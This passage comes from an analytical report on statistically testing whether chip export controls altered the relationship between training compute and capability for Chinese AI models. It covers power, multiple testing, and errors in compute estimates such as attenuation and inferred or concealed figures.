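Significance would be much easier to reach in the last row, because the Chinese group would only need to be among the six most extreme of 120. But that row requires a third Chinese developer with suitable models from both before and after the date. Moonshot cannot be that developer for the second rule, because its first model in Epoch AI's data came out in July 2025.

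Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber developed a related method for policies that affect few groups. It uses the comparison group to measure how much developers vary when no policy affects them, then tests whether the affected developers' changes are unusual by that standard. The method requires many comparison developers and assumes that their unexplained changes have the same distribution as those of the affected developers.

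In the previous section's placebo comparison, the five developers outside China changed by an average of 4.5 points at equal compute, with a standard deviation of 6.2. Alibaba's change was only two points below that average.

For a comparison of one affected developer with five others, the same numbers give a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 × 6.2 × √(1 + 1/5), or 19 points, before any allowance for the small sample. Detecting a three-point break would take about 67 developers in each group. Using several models per developer would reduce the random part of the 6.2-point spread but would not remove real differences in how fast developers improve. The small number of independent developers therefore limits the test more than the small number of models does.

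### How soon a doubled rate of progress shows up

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their benchmark-stitching method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They generated artificial models whose capability rose at a constant rate until a known date and then rose faster, while benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They estimated each model's capability from the resulting scores, without using the true values. They then fitted a line with one break to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

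With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

This speed came with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. In its short account of the research, Epoch AI says the method can "reliably detect" a doubling within two to three months but doesn't mention the false alarms.

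Suppose that one period in ten contains a real doubling and that the method detects every one. Out of 100 periods, it would raise ten correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which is reasonable given this error rate.

A break in the compute slope would be much harder to detect than the accelerations in these simulations, even if every compute figure were exact. An acceleration becomes easier to detect over time because each new release extends the range of dates. If progress doubles from 8 to 16 points a year, models released a year later are eight points above the old line. If the compute slope falls from ten to seven points per tenfold increase in compute, the expected gap between models trained with 3.0 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP shrinks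 by only 0.6 points, however long the analyst waits. Evidence of that change grows quickly only if developers train models over a wider range of compute, which is difficult when chips are short.

The simulated doubling is also a much larger proportional change than a 30% fall in slope, and it applies to frontier models from any country. A test of the export controls has to detect a break in only the Chinese models that have compute estimates.

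### How many tests a few choices create

An analyst looking for a break must choose a date, a measure of capability and a set of models. None of these choices has an obvious right answer:

| Choice | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Break date | October 2022, November 2023, April 2024, September 2025 | 4 |
| Capability measure | ECI, METR's time horizon, MMLU-Pro, MATH Level 5 | 4 |
| Models | record-setters, the ten largest at release, all models | 3 |
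| Type of break | level, slope | 2 |

Together they produce 96 test results (4 × 4 × 3 × 2). If there were no break and the tests were independent, about five would be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The tests use many of the same models, so the real chance is lower. Even if the 96 tests were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance would still be 40%.

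As with break dates, an analyst who chooses a specification after looking at a chart has this multiple-testing problem even without running all 96 tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 96 tests, an estimate must be 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 2.8 standard errors to 4.3. This correction is too strict for overlapping tests, but it shows how much an open-ended search can reduce power that is already low.

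Published estimates of the 2024 acceleration show how much such choices matter, even when no one is searching for a particular result. In the data used by Ho and colleagues, progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for an acceleration. Epoch AI, using the ECI and a later set of models, does report an acceleration that month, of 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. An analyst who wanted to link the change to a chip rule could choose between dates six months apart.

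Trying several specifications is good practice if the analyst reports all of them. Mertens and colleagues repeated their main analysis with quarterly periods, with a smooth time trend, with two asymmetric versions of the S-shaped function, with a mathematics benchmark, and without 16 models whose compute figures came from an outside estimator. The main conclusions held each time. But their table of slope changes covers only one combination, MMLU-Pro with three periods, so readers can't tell how much the slope changes depend on the specification.

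Pre-registration would prevent a search for significant results. Before seeing the scores, the analyst publishes the break date, the capability measure, the rule for including models and the test. Anything tried later counts as exploration. It is too late to do this for the 2022 and 2023 rules, because researchers have already studied the models that followed them, but it is still possible for models trained on H200s, since most of those models have yet to appear. A registered test could use the ordinary threshold of 2.0 standard errors, but it would include no more models than an unregistered one.

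A Bayesian analysis adds information from outside the sample by starting with a prior, a range of plausible values and their probabilities. The Llama families suggest a slope of around ten, so an analyst might use a normal prior with a mean of ten and a standard deviation of three. Combining that prior with the eleven-model estimate of 2.5, which has a standard error of 4.2, gives a slope of 7.4 with a standard deviation of 2.4. A looser prior, with a standard deviation of six, gives a slope of 4.9. Most of the first estimate's precision comes from the Llama models, so the second is better for readers who doubt that Chinese developers have similar slopes.

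The data would change an analyst's beliefs about a slope break even less. Suppose the prior is centred on no change with a standard deviation of two points, which implies a 7% probability of a fall of at least three points. An estimated fall of six points, with a standard error of 5.9, would raise that probability only to 10%.

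## How errors in compute estimates can hide or create a break

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most of the values in a compute-capability regression are estimates. At a slope of ten ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a twofold error in an estimate moves a model three points relative to the line, as much as the breaks in the earlier examples. Random errors flatten the slope, while errors that affect one country or period more than another can look just like a break.

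### From training details to FLOP

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from parameters and tokens, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about utilisation. DeepSeek published the chip-hours, parameters and tokens for V3, so an analyst can try both methods.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its estimated training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's table.

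The training took about 2.7 million H800-hours, or 9.7 billion chip-seconds. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate the chips would have performed 1.47 × 10²⁵ operations, so the count implies a utilisation of about 22%.

The 22% utilisation came from dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ by 1.47 × 10²⁵, so multiplying it back does not independently confirm either figure. The implied utilisation is useful only as a plausibility check, since a value of 2% or 90% would have pointed to a mistake. It would not expose deliberate under-reporting, because a developer that halved both its reported token count and its reported chip-hours would leave the implied utilisation unchanged.

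Without the token count, an analyst would have had to assume a utilisation, and the usual range for large runs is 30–50%:

| Peak speed (operations per second) | Utilisation implied by the count | Compute at 30–50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | 34% | 2.9 to 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8-bit, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ | 22% | 4.4 to 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit at twice the 16-bit speed, 1.978 × 10¹⁵ | 17% | 5.8 to 9.6 × 10²⁴ |

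The last row is included because Nvidia chips of this generation normally do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. Its upper figure is nearly three times the count, and using it would make V3 look almost five points worse for its compute.

Denain and Wu assume utilization of only 15–35% for Chinese developers' main training runs, because the H800 has slower connections and memory than the H100. If H800 clusters achieve 25% and an analyst assumes 40% for everyone, the compute estimates for Chinese models are 1.6 times too high, and those models appear to fall two points below the line relating capability to compute. The false break would begin when developers switched to the H800, which Nvidia made because of the first chip rule. Difference-in-differences would not remove the break, because it would affect only Chinese models.

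Estimates from cost statements are even less precise. The analyst divides the cost by a price per chip-hour to get chip-hours, then proceeds as before. Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Combined with their range for utilisation, these prices give an almost fivefold range of compute even when the cost is known exactly, which it seldom is. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

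### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels, each corresponding to a 90% interval. The values in the last two columns are based on the assumptions that the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale and that the slope is ten.

| Label | 90% interval | Standard deviation of log₁₀(C) | Interval in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | 0.29 | ±5 |
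| Likely | within a factor of 10 | 0.61 | ±10 |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | 0.91 | ±15 |

The labels are coarse and often overstate the uncertainty in compute, because each one describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain. V3 is labeled "Confident", but a compute estimate based on its published parameter and token counts is probably within much less than a factor of three of the true value, if the published figures are true.

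Epoch AI's ranges for particular models are narrower than its confidence labels imply. Its range for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a factor of two either side of the central estimate. Its range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a factor of three either side. Epoch AI's table to December 2025 labels GPT-4 "Likely" and GPT-5 "Speculative", but the organisation's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

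Some estimates also changed between a list that ends in mid-2025 and the December table. The figures for Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by about a quarter and GPT-4.5's rose sixfold, while GPT-4's stayed at 2.1 × 10²⁵.

### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to compute, using models with known compute that are at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then finds the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

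To test the method, the analysts hid the compute of models for which they knew it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0:

| Hidden model | Actual compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |

All three compute estimates for Chinese models were too high, by a factor of about 2.1 on average. Errors in this direction would be expected if those models were more efficient than the reference group, because the method counts greater efficiency as extra compute. But three models are weak evidence of a pattern, and two of the three Llama 3 estimates were also too high when the analysts hid that whole family.

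On the invented line used earlier, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should score 130. Suppose a developer has improved its methods, and its model scores 133 with the same compute. An analyst who infers compute from the score will estimate 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because that is where the line predicts 133, and the level break will disappear from the data. Compute inferred this way puts every model on the line, whatever its score, so it can't be used to test whether the line still holds.

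Including models with inferred compute also distorts the test. If compute is inferred for a third of the models released after a date, a true break of three points would be estimated as two. The inferred models also lie unusually close to the fitted line, which makes the standard errors too small.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes inferred compute figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and, apparently, GPT-4 Turbo. The figure for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also seems to be inferred. It is more than twice the estimate for Qwen3-Max, so it would strongly influence any slope fitted to Chinese models.

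GPT-4.5 shows how much underperformance a benchmark-based compute estimate can hide. Its earlier figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP apparently came from benchmarks too. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of those ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶. The December table lists 3.8 × 10²⁶. With that figure, GPT-4.5 looks almost eight points worse for its compute than it did with the earlier one.

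Epoch AI's December table has no compute figure for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, so a regression on it would drop them automatically. Analysts using older data have to check the database field that records how each figure was obtained.

### Why random errors flatten the slope

Let x be a model's true log compute and X = x + u the estimate, where the error u is unrelated to x and to capability. A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. The error adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance, so

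observed slope = true slope × var(x) / [var(x) + var(u)]

This shrinking is called attenuation. Its size depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of true compute. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.15, or a factor of 1.4, would be modest, since Denain and Wu's range for utilisation alone implies 0.14.

| | Compute spread evenly over three orders of magnitude | Compute with a standard deviation of 0.2 |
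|---|---|---|
| True variance | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Error variance | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Ratio of true to total variance | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Observed slope if the true slope is 10 | 9.7 | 6.4 |

If models released before some date span the wide range of compute and later models span the narrow one, the fitted slope falls by a third, slightly more than in the invented break from ten to seven. The fall comes only from the narrower range, because compute is as productive and the estimates are as accurate as before. Chip controls could narrow the range by keeping Chinese developers from training larger models, so controls that limit compute without affecting efficiency could still produce an apparent slope break.

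The slope may shrink more for the eleven Chinese models in the previous section than in the narrow case, because their standard deviation of 0.20 already includes the errors in the compute estimates. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true compute values have a standard deviation of only 0.13, and the estimated slope shrinks to 44% of its true value.

Attenuation can create a level break too. Suppose a shortage halves every Chinese developer's compute, which lowers scores by three points without changing the true relationship between compute and capability. In a regression with a slope of 6.4, the fall in compute accounts for only 1.9 of those points, and the other 1.1 appear as a fall in capability at a given level of compute.

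Developer effects make the problem worse, because they leave only the variation within each developer to estimate the slope. If compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 and two-thirds of its variance lies between developers, the same errors reduce a slope of 10 to 9.2 without developer effects and to 7.9 with them. But developer effects also remove bias from differences in skill, so an analyst has to weigh one bias against the other.

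Some errors do not flatten the slope. When developers report chip-hours accurately and the analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every run, the true compute values scatter around the estimates, rather than the estimates around the true values. As long as utilisation is unrelated to chip-hours, the slope is right on average and only the scatter grows. But if larger clusters achieve lower utilisation, the analyst overstates compute most for the largest runs, and the slope is again too flat.

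### Missing and concealed compute

In Epoch AI's December table, most recent closed American models have no compute estimate, while most Chinese models with open weights do. GPT-5 has the highest score of any model with an estimate, but Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and others scored higher. The difference has more to do with openness than nationality, since Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own service, have no estimates either.

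Missing compute figures don't bias the estimated line if developers withhold them only because a model is large. The remaining models still scatter around the same line, although over a shorter range. Bias arises when disclosure depends on how well a model scores for its compute. A low training cost is good publicity, so developers have more reason to publish it when a model is unusually efficient. If scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of three points and developers disclose compute only for models above it, the disclosed models average 2.4 points above the line. A change from full to selective disclosure would then look like an upward break of 2.4 points.

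The American models that do have estimates are an odd selection as well. Five closed models from 2025 have both figures:

| Model | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 | 141.6 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | 35 | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 38 | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | 50 | 147.4 |

A line fitted to these five models falls by about three points for each tenfold increase in compute. This doesn't show that compute makes models worse, because GPT-5 came out after the other four and benefited from newer methods. Three of the five come from exceptionally large training runs, which tend to attract reports about the chips used. Using these models as the comparison group would make Chinese developers look very efficient.

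Export controls give Chinese developers a further reason to withhold or understate their training compute. A company that trained on smuggled chips, or on rented ones it would rather not discuss, can leave out its hardware or underreport its training. Open weights only partly limit this, because anyone can count a published model's parameters but must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. There is no public estimate of how often Chinese developers understate their compute, and figures on chip smuggling don't measure it.

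Concealment would have to be widespread or extreme to create a large average break. If every Chinese developer began reporting half its true compute, Chinese models would appear to score three points higher at a given level of compute. If only one model in five had a false figure, those figures would have to be about 1/32 of the true compute to have the same effect. The risk is greater in a small sample. Four of the eleven Chinese models build on DeepSeek's V3 run, so if that run used twice the reported compute, the eleven models' average score at a given level of compute would appear about one point too high.

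### Computing that C leaves out

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, as for everything afterwards. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then grew quickly. Epoch AI mentions one estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

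An analyst who counts only pre-training makes a growing error:

| Post-training compute, as a share of pre-training | Apparent gain at given compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 points |
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 100% | 3.0 points |

If developers in both countries expand post-training at the same rate, the error from leaving it out of compute estimates cancels in difference-in-differences, but errors from recording it inconsistently do not. Epoch AI's table lists more compute for R1 than for V3's pre-training, and more for Kimi K2 Thinking than for Kimi K2. But it lists the same figure for R1-0528 as for R1, although R1-0528 scores 2.4 points higher, and the same figure for both versions of Qwen3-235B. Any extra compute used for those updates appears in the regression as better methods.

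Chip-hours are a poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them less fully than pre-training does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range for reinforcement learning of 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale differ by a factor of about three.

Models also use compute when they answer. Two models with the same C can score differently because one reasons for longer, and C counts only training compute. Analysts usually handle this by fitting reasoning models separately or by recording how many tokens each model used on the benchmark. Recording tokens would be better, but evaluators would have to publish the counts.

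The compute of a teacher model is harder to assign. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its data. Suppose a student is trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a trillion tokens written by a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so writing the data took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding that to the student's total makes an adjustment of 1.5 points. If the teacher's own training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, adding all of it makes an adjustment of about 15 points. Neither choice is obviously correct, because a teacher can generate data for many students.

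### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to drop weak estimates. Keeping only the seven "Confident" models among the eleven and controlling for release date gives a slope of 0.7 with a standard error of 10, compared with a slope of 2.5 and a standard error of 4.2 for the full sample. The standard error more than doubles because this drops Qwen3-Max, which has a speculative estimate but supplied most of the variation in compute. Dropping models assumes that the quality of an estimate is unrelated to a model's efficiency. It would also remove all five of the closed American models above, leaving mostly open models in the test.

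Inferred compute is a different matter. An analyst should always drop those figures, because no adjustment can restore information that was never in them.

Many analysts instead use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a compute value for each model from its interval, refit the regression, and repeat thousands of times. The range of results shows how sensitive the slope is to the compute estimates, but the average is not a corrected slope, because each draw adds new error to an estimate that already contains some. In the narrow case above, the original estimates give a slope of 6.4 and the redrawn ones average 4.7, further from the true value of 10. Simulation-extrapolation adds error in steps, tracks how the slope declines, and projects back to the slope expected with no error. To use it, analysts must know the size of the original errors and choose the right shape of curve for the projection.

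The analyst must also decide which errors models share. In each simulation draw, Denain and Wu use the same utilisation and price for all models, arguing that these mostly reflect market conditions. An error shared by every model shifts the whole fitted line along the compute axis without reducing its slope. But if only Chinese models trained on H800s share the error, it creates a false level break, and a simulation that draws each model's error independently will understate that risk.

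Errors-in-variables regression divides the observed slope by the ratio of true to total variance. In the narrow case, 6.4 / 0.64 recovers the true slope of ten, but only because the error's size is known:

| Assumed standard deviation of the errors | Corrected slope |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.6 |
| 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 18 |

Confidence labels cannot provide the error variance needed for the correction. Even the "Confident" label implies a standard deviation of 0.29, larger than the total spread of 0.20 among the eleven Chinese models, so the correction would require a negative true variance. The errors must be smaller than the label suggests, or largely shared across models. The correction also increases the standard error along with the slope, so it does not make a break easier to detect.

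A second, independent estimate of each model's compute can take the place of a known error variance. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. If X₂ is the second estimate, then

corrected slope = cov(X₂, capability) / cov(X₂, X)

The errors drop out of both covariances if they are unrelated to each other and to capability. For example, X could be the compute count from parameters and tokens, and X₂ an estimate from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation. If the utilisation were instead inferred from the count, X₂ would be a copy of X and the attenuation would remain. The method requires both sets of figures, which few developers publish.

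The chip rules changed how much compute developers had, but they may not be a valid instrument for compute. A valid instrument affects capability only through compute, and the rules would fail this condition if they also changed developers' methods, which is the break under test.

If the errors are random and unrelated, the true slope can be bounded without knowing their size. The ordinary slope is too low on average, while regressing compute on capability and inverting the result gives a slope that is too high. The true value lies between the two, apart from sampling error. For the eleven Chinese models, with no control for date, the bounds are about 8 and 124, which are too far apart to be useful.

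The most informative check on a level break is to calculate how large an error in the compute estimates would explain it away. That error equals the break's compute-equivalent factor, which depends on the assumed slope. To explain a rise of three points, the estimates of Chinese compute after the break date would have to be too low relative to those for the other groups. They would have to be too low by a factor of 2 if the slope is ten points per tenfold increase in compute, or 2.7 if it is seven.
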